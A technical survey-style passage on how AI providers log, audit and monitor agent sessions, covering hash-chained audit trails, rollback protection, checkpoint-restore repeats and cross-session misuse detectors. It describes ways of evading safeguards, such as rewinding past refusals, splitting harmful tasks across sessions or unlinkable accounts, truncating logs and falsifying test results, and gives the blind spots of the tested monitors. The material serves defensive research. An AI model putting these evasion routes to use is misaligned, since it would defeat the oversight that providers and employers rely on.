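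The case gives providers that are deciding whether to store abandoned branches a strong reason to keep retention periods short. The users whose chats the court preserved had done nothing wrong and weren't parties to the dispute. A safety log carries the same risk, however carefully the company limits its staff's access. Storing the data with the customer may reduce the risk, but DeepLearning.AI's article notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has addressed whether a lawsuit against the AI company could reach those logs.

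### Keeping a score instead of the text

A provider can answer part of the privacy objection by keeping the result of a check and deleting the conversation. Anthropic already keeps risk scores from flagged chats for five years longer than the chats themselves.

In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which takes the idea further. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. The text stays on the customer's own infrastructure or, in a version OpenAI was still developing, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the text to appeal. The system is for business and API customers, so people with ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions keep their existing settings.

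This protects the text from OpenAI's employees better than from its software. As DeepLearning.AI's article notes, a program has to decrypt a conversation to scan it, wherever the conversation is stored. When the article appeared, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its design.

Scores preserve much of what a monitor needs. If the server keeps the tree with a category and a score for each turn, it can still find three flagged requests under one parent, and it has a record of when each arrived. That would be enough to identify most users who keep trying after being flagged.

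A record of flags and passes isn't enough to judge edited or rewound conversations. A developer who clarifies a request and a misuser who disguises one can both leave a record of three cybersecurity flags followed by a pass. A reviewer with only that record can't tell the two apart, and can't tell whether one harmless file caused all three flags. If the text has been deleted, nobody can run a better classifier on it either.

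Under its rules for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), Google may process the logs into "anonymized shingles", a possible middle ground between keeping a score and keeping the full text. In the standard technique, shingles are short overlapping runs of words. A sentence of 20 words has 18 three-word shingles, and changing one word in the middle alters three of them. The old and new sentences share 15 of 21 distinct shingles, or 71%. Ordinary hashes of the two sentences would have nothing in common. If a provider kept a scrambled form of the shingles, it could establish that four requests were near-copies, but it couldn't easily read them and wouldn't know what the changed word was.

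For someone flagged by mistake, keeping only the classifier's score can be worse than keeping the conversation. When misuse is rare, most first flags would be errors. Under Anthropic's retention periods, a mistaken score could remain on file for five years after the text that would prove it wrong is deleted. A score that can count against someone should expire no later than the evidence behind it, unless a reviewer has confirmed the score.

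A company that keeps its own records can consult them and appeal. Its employees may be unable to do so, as may a developer whose local transcript has expired. Anyone who appeals also gives up the privacy that the arrangement was meant to protect, because they have to hand over the text to clear themselves.

Anthropic's version relies on the customer even more. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes storing activity data in the customer's own cloud account and sending flags directly to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic developed the plan with more than 100 customers, including large banks whose staff already have clearance to read sensitive material. A bank's security team is probably better than anyone at Anthropic at reviewing cases of a stolen password or a rogue employee, because it knows what the account's owner normally does.

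The arrangement is much weaker when the customer misuses the model. The platform in the chikungunya case, for example, had hidden its content behind a zero-retention service. If a platform like that held the only copy of its conversations, alerts sent to its own staff would accomplish nothing. A provider that had only a category and a severity could close the account, but it would have to do so without reading the requests, which the platform would have a strong reason to withhold.

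## Audit trails that record edits

An audit trail is a lasting record of events that a reviewer can check later. In an agent session, those events include rewinds, forks, deletions and summaries. A stored conversation can settle a dispute only if it includes these edits and a reviewer can tell whether anyone has changed the record since. Current logging products record the edits only indirectly or leave them out.

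### What the trail needs to contain

An audit trail should contain the records needed to check the claims that people will want to check. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that a claim about an agent is checkable only if it specifies the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding whether it holds. For example, to check the claim "in March, nobody on our staff rewound past a refusal and then got the same work done with new wording", a reviewer needs the refusals, the rewinds and every wording tried, in order and linked to a person.

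For the firmware developer who rewound after a blocklist triggered a flag in turn 40, a sufficient trail might look like this.

| Entry | Event | Follows from | Made by | Flag or outside effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turn 40 begins | Turn 39 | Developer | None |
| 2 | Shell command burns the fuses on board four | Turn 40 | Agent | Permanent change to board four |
| 3 | Agent opens the blocklist | Turn 40 | Agent | Cybersecurity flag |
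| 4 | Rewind to the end of turn 39 | Turn 40 | Developer | None |
| 5 | New turn 40 begins | Turn 39 | Developer | None |
| 6 | Summary replaces turns 1 to 30 | New turn 40 | Agent software | None |

The third column lets a reviewer rebuild the tree of branches. The fourth shows whether a person or a software routine made the edit, which matters because Anthropic advises developers to have their software reset the context automatically after a refusal. The log also needs an entry linking the two sessions of each fork, and one giving the time and author of each deletion without the deleted text. Entry 2 would help the developer most. After the rewind, the agent's context covers only three finished boards, so if the software added this entry to the context, it could keep the agent from programming board four again.

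An audit entry for an outside action should include its details, such as the recipient of an email. Zhao examined a September 2026 draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many internet standards. The draft's minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested, but not these details.

An approval's strength as evidence also depends on who recorded it. In Zhao's hypothetical example, an agent emails a document to a press address after a confirmation in the agent's own chat window. The company's authorisation server, which issues permissions, has no record of a permission for that email, so the agent's log shows only that someone using a certain account clicked a button. A permission from a separate system, naming the recipient and the attachment, would be much stronger evidence.

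Zhao allows a claim to be judged contradicted, supported or undecidable. One proven case in which a user rewound past a refusal and then succeeded by rewording the request would contradict the company's claim about March, even if other records were missing. Supporting the claim is harder, because the reviewer needs evidence that the log would have captured every such case. If the company had lost an hour of entries, the claim could be undecidable.

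### User, employer or provider

Claude Code's local transcript is detailed, but the user controls it. A company can have Claude Code run a script that archives the transcript when a session ends, though the user can still alter it before then. Anthropic also treats the file format as internal and changes it between versions, so a script that reads the file directly can break with any release.

Employers can collect their own logs through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending measurements and event records to a central collector. According to Anthropic, administrators can lock the collector's address through settings that override a developer's own. Developers may still be able to turn off an export unless administrators lock that setting too.

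These logs record approvals better than edits. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability*, explains that Codex records whether a person or a configured policy approved each tool call. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, lists five types of event that Claude Code exports: model requests, tool results, approval decisions, user prompts and errors. The monitoring company OpenObserve describes another event for refused requests, and notes that Claude Code removes prompt text unless the customer chooses to include it.

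None of these events records a rewind. A reviewer could sometimes infer one, because each model request comes with token counts and a rewind makes the next request shorter. But compaction also shortens the next request, and with the prompt text removed, the reviewer couldn't compare the wording before and after to tell the two apart.

Anthropic's record for large customers is closer to a real edit log. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, the company records Claude Code sessions on its servers as requests arrive, and an employer's compliance staff can download them. If the user's software rewrites or compacts the history mid-session, the transcript gets a marker at that point and continues with the new content. Anthropic's example is compaction, but a rewind should also count as a rewrite. If the user's software supplies an assistant message that Anthropic can't match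 to a recorded response, the transcript labels it as unverified. A reviewer can use these markers and labels to find changes to the history and some invented turns.

Anthropic doesn't describe any field in the record for who made an edit or why. Clearing the context starts a separate session record, so a reviewer has to connect the two. The transcript omits the model's reasoning and the system prompt, and it marks some turns as unavailable without indicating whether Anthropic never stored the text or is withholding it. Sessions under zero data retention aren't available, nor are Claude Code sessions that use an ordinary API key or another company's cloud. Anthropic keeps the content of covered sessions for six years by default, compared with the usual 30 days for business customers.

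| Where the record is | Who can alter or remove it | Who can read it | Evidence of a rewind |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's machine | The user | The user and anyone with access to the machine | Probably an abandoned branch |
| Employer's collector | The employer's administrators | Staff with access to the logs | A shorter request, which could also be compaction |
| Anthropic's servers | Anthropic, and the employer through its retention setting | The employer's compliance staff and, under set conditions, Anthropic's staff | Probably a marker where the history changed |

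Someone could change each copy. Vaughan suggests sending Codex events to storage that doesn't allow overwriting, which protects entries after they arrive but not in transit. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes a similar point about append-only logs, which let software add entries but not change old ones. A reviewer still has to trust the operator if the operator runs the log.

### Hash chains

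Tamper evidence makes changes to a log detectable, though it doesn't prevent them. It relies on hashes, the short fingerprints that Anthropic's fallback system also uses to recognise a conversation. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash from text of any length.

In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the one before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ means joining the two, and *H* is the hash function. Suppose someone edits entry 3 of the firmware trail to remove the cybersecurity flag. The stored *h*₃ then no longer matches the entry. If they replace *h*₃ as well, *h*₄ no longer matches, because it was computed from the old *h*₃, and so on up to *h*₆.

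Someone who can write to the whole log can instantly recompute *h*₃ to *h*₆. One defence is to include a secret key in the calculation. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested this on ten-entry logs, with 100 trials of each of five kinds of tampering, such as changing, removing or reordering entries. The check detected the tampering in all 500 trials. This is mathematically expected when the attacker doesn't have the key, so the result mainly confirms that the software works.

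Cutting entries off the end of the log is the closest equivalent to a rewind, but none of the five methods does this. If someone removes the last three of ten entries, the remaining seven still form a valid chain. A reader who has only those seven can't detect the cut without knowing how long the log used to be.

The other defence is to give a copy of the latest hash to someone else. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, numbers each row and makes the latest hash available so a company can store it elsewhere. Without that outside copy, a privileged insider could rewrite the whole table undetected.

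A chain can also survive the erasure of personal data. In *aiAuthZ*, each row's hash covers a hash of the text, called a digest, rather than the text itself. When the retention period ends, the software erases the text, keeps the row and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain still verifies. However, someone could recover a short text such as a phone number by hashing every possible number until one matched the digest. Adding a random value to the text before hashing it, then deleting that value along with the text, would prevent this.

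### Merkle trees and public logs

To check one entry against the latest hash of a chain, a reviewer must obtain every later entry and recompute every later hash. In a log of a million entries, that could take nearly a million calculations, but a Merkle tree makes the check much shorter.

With eight events, the software hashes each event, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then a single root. To prove that event 3 is in the log, it supplies three hashes: one for event 4, one for events 1 and 2 together, and one for events 5 to 8. The reviewer hashes event 3, combines the result with those three hashes in order, and checks that the final hash equals the root. Doubling the number of events adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) events needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

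The same structure allows a consistency proof, which shows that today's log begins with all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. An employer that saved yesterday's root could therefore detect a deletion without downloading the log.

These methods are much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for sealing records of agent runs, traces linked hashes to Haber and Stornetta's 1991 work on time-stamping documents. Schneier and Kelsey (1999) protected logs on machines that an intruder might later take over. Their logger derives a new key for each entry and erases the old one, so an intruder who gets the current key can't forge earlier entries. Crosby and Wallach (2009) described tree-based logs with short proofs. Certificate Transparency applied the idea across the internet, with public logs of the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity, so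 website owners can notice a certificate they never requested.

A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different people, each valid on its own. Open Source Summit's *The Architecture of Accountability* (2026) describes how outside witnesses prevent this by checking that the operator's signed summaries of the log are consistent. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often run only some of the necessary checks and assume they have verified everything. It also distinguishes checking the operator from checking the entries, because a correctly run log can contain a record of something harmful.

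*Access Transparency* describes a signed, append-only log, now in beta, that records when Anthropic employees view an eligible customer's prompts and responses. Customers can check the log's proofs on their own computers. The log doesn't cover what users do, but the same design could record every rewind without storing any of the conversation.

### Why a signature doesn't show the latest version

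A provider could sign each conversation after every turn. Anyone could then verify that the provider had issued exactly that text, so users could no longer insert turns that never happened. But a signature stays valid after the conversation continues. If the provider signs turns 1 to 5 and the classifier then flags turn 6, the user can send back the signed copy of turns 1 to 5 with a new request, and the provider can't tell from the signature that turn 6 ever existed.

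*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in older research on rollback protection, which is about how to tell whether someone has restored a system to an "authentic but stale or forked version". Detecting this requires a counter or the latest hash, stored where the person holding the old copy can't reset it.

For a conversation, the provider could store a counter and the latest hash under each session's identifier. If the user returns with turns 1 to 5 and the stored counter is at 6, the provider knows that the user has gone back. With an eight-byte counter and a 32-byte hash, a billion sessions would take up 40 gigabytes, not counting the identifiers. The provider doesn't have to store any text, but it does have to include the identifier in what it signs, or the user could present the old history as a new session.

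Systems with rollback protection normally reject an old state. A provider would do better to accept it and log a rewind, because rewinding is normal and useful. The counter would then record the rewind without making it harder to recover from a false alarm.

Research on fork consistency deals with the reverse case, in which users don't trust the server that holds the log. A dishonest server can show two users different histories, but each new entry covers the previous hash, so the server can't merge the histories later without one of the users noticing. The users can also expose the split by comparing their latest hashes once. An employer and a provider could run the same comparison every night. Forks that users make on purpose wouldn't trigger an alarm as long as the log contains both branches.

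### Records that were false from the start

None of these techniques can reveal what the log's writer left out. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a coding agent called aider. They added a hash chain to its log, then made the software omit the model's reply from the log in 14 runs and add a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. All 28 false records passed the hash chain's verification. A second log, which recorded traffic between the software and the model from outside, exposed every one.

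Such gaps also occur when no one is trying to deceive. Another tool, SWE-agent, failed to record some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs because it rejected certain replies without saving them or recording the rejections. Dai and colleagues audited 16 agent frameworks and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote them.

In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing two logs revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, the method initially flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, and the number fell to one only after the researchers had seen the data and added exemptions. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so alterations could be harder to detect in longer sessions with many edits.

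Zhao gives a short proof that a second writer is necessary. If two versions of March differ only in one forbidden action that the agent's software didn't record, the logs are identical, and no rule based only on those logs can establish that the agent followed the policy. Similarly, a monitor that reads only the edited conversation can't tell whether a rewind removed a forbidden action.

The provider's log can serve as the second record, at least for what passes through the model. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the outside log exactly. But a provider can't observe what happens on the user's machine. In another experiment, the researchers had the agent software change a failed test into a pass before the result reached the model or the log, so the model traffic also contained the false result. Only a log of the processes on the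 machine showed the change, and it did so in all 11 runs that had a failed result to change. For the firmware developer, a reliable record of the burned fuses would have to come from the programming device or the computer attached to it.

### Actions that repeat after a restore

An incomplete trail can also cause new damage. Many agent frameworks save checkpoints so that a run can continue after a crash or a human decision. Restoring a checkpoint, like rewinding, doesn't undo an email or a payment, and an agent with no record of the action may repeat it.

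*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends Bob $500, crashes after the transfer, and restarts from a checkpoint before it. Banks usually catch repeated requests by their reference number, but the model generates a new number on the second attempt, so the bank treats the request as a new payment and Bob gets $1,000. In tests with simulated services, Claude Code running an open-weight model repeated the action after all 10 restores, but never in 10 runs without a restore.

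The researchers also tested whether an agent could reuse an approval meant for one action. An employee gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, lets the agent do it, rewinds the conversation to just after the approval, and directs the agent to delete another customer's data. Like an old signed history, the reused approval is genuine but out of date. The second deletion succeeded in both attempts when the service checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed every time when the service kept a list of used approvals.

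Changing the order of the steps doesn't solve the problem. If the agent pays first and logs the payment afterwards, a crash in between can lead to a second payment. If it logs first, a crash can leave a record of a payment that never happened. Wu and colleagues caused a failure between the two steps in 96 workflows. After recovery, 90 repeated or skipped an action when the agent acted first, and 93 did when it logged first.

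Those rates apply to the worst possible moment, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. In 1,735 runs of ordinary benchmark tasks, 2.3% left an outside effect that the restored agent had no record of, but few of those tasks could have left one, so the risk would be higher for an agent that makes payments.

Developers can't rely on frameworks to handle this consistently. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks and found that no two behaved the same way. According to its documentation, one of them, CrewAI, doesn't repeat completed work in a restored run, but in the tests it did. Anthropic states that Claude Code doesn't rerun a tool that was still running when a session crashed. This avoids one kind of repeat, but the user then has to check whether the action was half finished.

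Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible action, along with its details and branch. When a restored agent makes the same request again, the software returns the old result instead of repeating the action. If the request differs in substance, the agent must explicitly start a new branch. They haven't built or tested this system, and it relies on a language model to decide which differences matter. A simpler safeguard for payments would be for ordinary software to assign each payment's reference number and reuse it after a restore, so the bank can recognise the repeat.

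### What EU law requires

Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. This requirement was due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed it, according to the National Law Review. For stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, it now starts on December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI built into products, Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives August 2, 2028.

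Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. A coding agent that repairs a login page probably doesn't qualify, while an agent that ranks job applicants probably does. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires companies to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Claude Code keeps local transcripts for 30 days by default, which would be too short if those transcripts were the only logs.

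Article 12 doesn't mention rewinds, and Zhao notes that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. As of September 2026, an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft, and a European one was awaiting approval. For now, a company could meet the basic duty with a log that records every message but no edits.

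### When someone has to read it

An audit trail is useful only if someone reads it. A company with 500 developers who each run ten sessions a day would produce 5,000 transcripts daily, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 400 hours. Software would have to select which transcripts people review, for example by searching for a refusal followed by a rewind and a similar request.

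Even careful reviewers can miss edits. When Dai and colleagues gave altered records to AI reviewers, the best overall noticed only about half of the alterations. Another caught 85% but also wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered records. Human reviewers, deciding by majority, caught 37%. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* says that every request for compliance data creates a log entry, so a company could discover that nobody has opened its transcripts for months.

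Even when people read the trail closely, they usually see an action too late to prevent harm. New messages typically appear in Anthropic's session transcripts within minutes, but an agent can delete a folder in less than a second. A record can prevent an action only if software has to check it before the action runs. Khan found that when several processes resumed from the same human approval at once, each could carry out the approved action. The remedy was a gate that makes each process claim the approval in a shared record before acting and lets only the first proceed. Without a similar check on the firmware developer's programming tool, the trail would record the second attempt on board four but not stop it.

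## Detecting misuse across sessions and accounts

A log that keeps every rewind can show a reviewer one whole conversation, but a person can spread a job over many. In a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets worldwide. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) reports that they divided the work into "small, seemingly innocent" tasks that looked like defensive security. A perfect record of any one session might have shown nothing wrong, and Anthropic identified the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

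Divided tasks are harder to find than repeated rewinds. A user who rewinds after every refusal leaves a flag each time, so the provider can start with the accounts that have flags. Someone who divides a task well may never trigger a flag, so the provider has to search the records of people it has no reason to suspect.

### The parts of a detector

Cross-session detectors differ a lot in detail, but most go through the same five steps.

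| Step | What the software does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Decides which sessions belong to one person or group | Colleagues who share an account look like one person |
| Condense | Reduces each session to a summary, a list of numbers or a checklist | The short version omits the detail that mattered |
| Group | Puts related sessions together | Parts of one job end up in different groups |
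| Score | Rates each group as a whole | Honest work on one subject adds up to a high score |
| Review | Sends the highest scores to a stronger model or a person | The decision comes after the harm |

Written summaries are the easiest condensed form for a person to check. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic uses them. A model first summarizes each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one context, so a second request can produce a report on all of a user's activity, with pointers to typical interactions. In the paper's example, a user asks Claude to click a button on a website, which could be a test of the site or part of a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and only the user's overall pattern of activity can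 distinguish the two.

Anthropic's staff judged 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. A 2024 model wrote them, so summaries from current models are probably better. At the 2024 rate, a report on 300 interactions would include about six incomplete summaries.

Brown and colleagues convert each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Their monitor keeps a running centre for each cluster of related requests. It compares the embedding *e* of a new request with every centre *c*ⱼ and picks the cluster with the largest product ⟨*e*, *c*ⱼ⟩. If even the best match is poor, the request starts a new cluster. If a million past requests form 10,000 clusters, comparing a new request with the centres takes 10,000 comparisons, whereas comparing it with every past request would take a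 million.

An ordinary monitor also gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Suppose the service refuses any request that scores 0.9 or more, and reviews a cluster when its five highest scores add up to more than 2. Five requests in a cluster that each score 0.5 would pass individually, but their total of 2.5 triggers a review, in which a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one harmful job. Few requests are reviewed this way, and the added delay is negligible for about 99% of traffic.

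### Suspicious prompts and accumulated results

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark from some of the same researchers, compared judging prompts with judging users. The researchers wrote biology and cybersecurity questions that safety-trained models refused and weaker models could not answer. They tested whether detectors could distinguish fragments of these questions from fragments of questions that models answer freely. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses.

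An off-the-shelf classifier, Llama Guard 3, scored 0.60 on the fragments and 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. Further training on similar examples raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89. The researchers then took the 30 most suspicious of a user's prompts, out of as many as 400, and had detectors judge them together.

| Detector | AUC for single prompts | AUC for users |
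|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 with further training | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B, a larger general model | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model improved much more when given the prompts together, presumably because it is better at identifying what they have in common. Every detector still produced many more false alarms when harmful prompts were only a small part of a user's activity.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) argue that a detector should record what users obtain rather than what they ask for, because anyone can give an innocent reason for a request. They first measured how much dividing a task affects the outcome. They ran two harmful tasks, one in phishing and one in weapon-making, on nine models. Each model attempted each task 20 times in each of three forms, for a total of 1,080 runs. A run succeeded if it produced at least half of the items on a checklist for the task.

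| How the task reached the model | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| In a single message | 18.7% |
| Over several turns of one conversation | 26% |
| In separate sessions | 37.4% |

Dividing the task among sessions doubled the success rate on average, although it made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. A conversation with abandoned branches probably falls between the last two rows. The model no longer reads a branch the user has left, but it still reads the turns before the branch, and the user keeps whatever the branch produced.

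Magnet, the detector, relies on experts to list the components of each kind of attack. For each session, a model reads only the assistant's output and records which components it contains as a row of ones and zeros, *v*ⱼ. The user's inventory combines the rows:

*V* = *v*₁ ∨ *v*₂ ∨ … ∨ *v*ₙ

The symbol ∨ means "or", so a component counts as soon as any session has produced it. If an attack has five components and three sessions give 10000, 00100 and 10010, the inventory is 10110, or three of the five. Magnet flags the user when the inventory covers a chosen share of any attack's components. Repeated requests and harmless sessions add nothing to the inventory.

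Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. Precision is the share of flags that were right, and recall is the share of attacks the detector flagged. Magnet's precision figure follows from its recall and its published combined score of 84.0%.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| Judges the user's 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% |
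| Magnet | About 95% | 75.0% |

Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions at all. Magnet's recall was only three percentage points higher than the second detector's, a difference that could be chance in a test of this size. Its lead was clearer when histories contained many repeated messages. With 25 times as many repeated messages, the second detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%.

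The precision figures give little indication of how Magnet would treat professionals, because the harmless histories in the test came from public chatbot conversations and failed attacks. A web developer may build a login form for one client, an email template for another and a hosting set-up for a third. All three are also components of phishing, and Magnet never removes components from its inventory. The test set was also balanced, so precision would be much lower in real traffic, where misuse is rare. Letting old components expire would help long-standing customers, but it would also help misusers who wait between steps.

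A log of rewinds would make this problem slightly worse, because components from abandoned branches would also go into the developer's inventory. Magnet would also fail to detect the user whose first three wordings were refused, because a refusal produces no component. A provider that wants to catch both repeated attempts and divided tasks needs one record of refusals and another of results.

### Whether the flag comes in time

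An attacker may finish before enough evidence builds up across sessions. Brown and colleagues tested their 2026 monitor on cyberattacks split into parts and hidden among harmless records of coding agents and web use. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of the attack's harmful requests. The "standard" monitor in the table reads one conversation at a time.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
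|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At a more sensitive setting, the cross-account monitor caught 85.0% of attacks in the larger stream, compared with 68.3% for a standard monitor. Its delay in the slowest cases was also shorter, at 25.4 harmful steps instead of 37.2, but an intruder can still do a lot of damage in 25 steps.

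The false-positive rates are too high for automatic refusals. A rate of 1.47% means the service would refuse one harmless conversation in 68, about 29 times the share of live traffic that Anthropic's system for detecting misuse related to weapons of mass destruction flagged. Real services also have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and Brown and colleagues found that their monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. A provider could more reasonably use such a score to choose cases for review.

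The same study has more encouraging evidence on repeated attempts. Six testers with full access to the monitor's workings attacked successive versions for two months, in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They found that the monitor sometimes put related requests in neighbouring clusters, which delayed review, and kept ambiguous examples in a cluster's memory too long, which caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems. To their surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because testers reused variants of the same attempt under different IDs.

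The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within one conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off. Rewordings after a refusal are also variants of one request, so this kind of monitor should group them well, provided it scores each request on arrival and keeps the score after the user rewinds. This is a prediction, because the four strategies the testers described did not include rewinding.

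A monitor can also flag too early. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, divided tasks within a single record instead of across sessions. Their benchmark therefore tests only the scoring step, which is whether a monitor that already has the right history can tell when the work becomes harmful. They built about 6,200 simulated records of agents at work and ran 17 monitor configurations on them. In the harmful records, they marked a "harm window" from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carried out the overall goal. A flag earned credit only if it fell within that window.

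These results are for divided tasks with Gemma 4 as the monitor. Each threshold allowed the monitor to flag at most 10% of harmless records.

| What the monitor read and judged | Harmful records flagged at any point | First flag within the window |
|---|---|---|
| The current message, for the agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole history, for overall intent | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole history, for the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
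| Suspicious passages extracted from the history | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Almost all of the mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves. Preparatory steps are the part of an attack that most resembles ordinary work, so a reviewer who sees only those steps has little basis for a decision, even when the misuse is real. The figures in the last column are also optimistic, since choosing thresholds on separate data lowered them by about 12 percentage points on average.

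The monitor that judged the intent of the whole history also did no better than chance on attacks by planted instructions, with an AUC of 0.52. The version that judged the agent's actions reached 0.985. A detector that looks only for malicious users can miss an outsider who has hijacked an honest user's agent.

Pramod and colleagues also made 1,644 copies of harmful records in which the agent refuses instead of complying. When the refusal came at the first harmful step, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the copies on most models. The researchers count these flags as false positives because the agent never did the harmful thing. This is right for deciding whether to stop an agent, but a provider reviewing an account's history also wants to know about refused requests. A log that includes rewinds should therefore record refusals as attempts, separately from completed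 actions.

### When nothing connects the accounts

All of these detectors need something that links the pieces, such as a user ID or similar wording. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what a monitor can do when a person uses accounts that the provider cannot connect and combines the answers elsewhere.

Suppose three accounts each ask for one component of a harmful program. They may belong to three strangers who each need one component for honest work, or to one person who wants all three. The provider receives the same text from the same accounts in the same order either way, so a monitor that relies only on this information can't distinguish the two cases. Better summaries or embeddings can't help, because the software computes them from the same text. The same reasoning applies to two users who reach an identical conversation,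 one by typing it and the other by rewinding.

A monitor can infer what a request is for. Five of the eight scoring methods that Sun and colleagues tested distinguished requests for a relevant component from unrelated traffic with an AUC of at least 0.969. But none of them could reliably identify who would end up with the answer.

Sun and colleagues worked out what this ignorance costs. They used 91 programming tasks with 365 components between them. In the simplest version, each component has one honest requester and one attacker, and the monitor can't tell them apart. Blocking one component is enough to stop a task, but on average it also means blocking one honest request. If the monitor blocks *B* honest requests, the lowest rate of attack success it can achieve is

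1 − *B*/91

Stopping every task blocks 91 of the 365 honest requests, or 25%. If the provider will accept blocking only 1% of honest requests, *B* is 3.65 and at least 96% of attacks succeed.

If honest users return under familiar accounts while attackers always arrive under new ones, stopping every attack requires blocking about 0.8% of the full set of 11,393 honest requests, compared with 17.54% when everyone arrives under a new account. The monitor achieves this by treating new accounts as suspicious, which disadvantages new customers. The result also depends on attackers getting only one attempt. If at most 1% of honest requests may be blocked, attack success rises to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

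The researchers tested ten policies, including one with no defence, a version of Brown and colleagues' clustering design, and one given the true purpose of every request. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same components and 0.5% of unrelated requests. On kinds of task new to the defences, every policy within these limits let at least 99% of attacks through on the first attempt and all of them by the second. A hypothetical monitor that was told who was pooling the answers stopped every attack without blocking anyone else.

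Differences in the honest users studied may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Brown and colleagues. In Brown and colleagues' 2026 monitoring study, the harmless traffic was mostly unrelated to the attacks. Sun and colleagues chose honest users who wanted the same components as the attackers, and they don't claim that this reflects any real service's traffic. Components that few honest people request, as in the first study, should be easier to trace than components of everyday programming, which are closer to the second.

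Sun and colleagues also test only whether a monitor can block requests as they arrive, while an investigator can act later and use other evidence. Anthropic did connect the 29 accounts of the man in Bangladesh who produced fake news. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment details, device fingerprints, login tokens and IP addresses, which are harder to vary across accounts than user IDs. Each of these can also link accounts that belong to different people, since an office may share one IP address and a family may pay with one card.

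A log of rewinds would not help link accounts used by the same person, because it only connects the branches of a single conversation.

### What providers look for

Microsoft has published the clearest public description of a deployed system, its abuse monitoring for the OpenAI models it hosts. According to Microsoft, classifiers first score prompts and replies for harmful content. A second stage analyses patterns in a customer's use, including how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour seems intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts count as a sign of intent.

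Microsoft may then sample the flagged material for review, usually by a language model. A person may take over if the model's confidence is too low. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can typically explain or fix the problem unless the abuse is severe or recurring. The classifiers score each request as the service processes it, so rewinding the conversation later shouldn't remove that score from the pattern.

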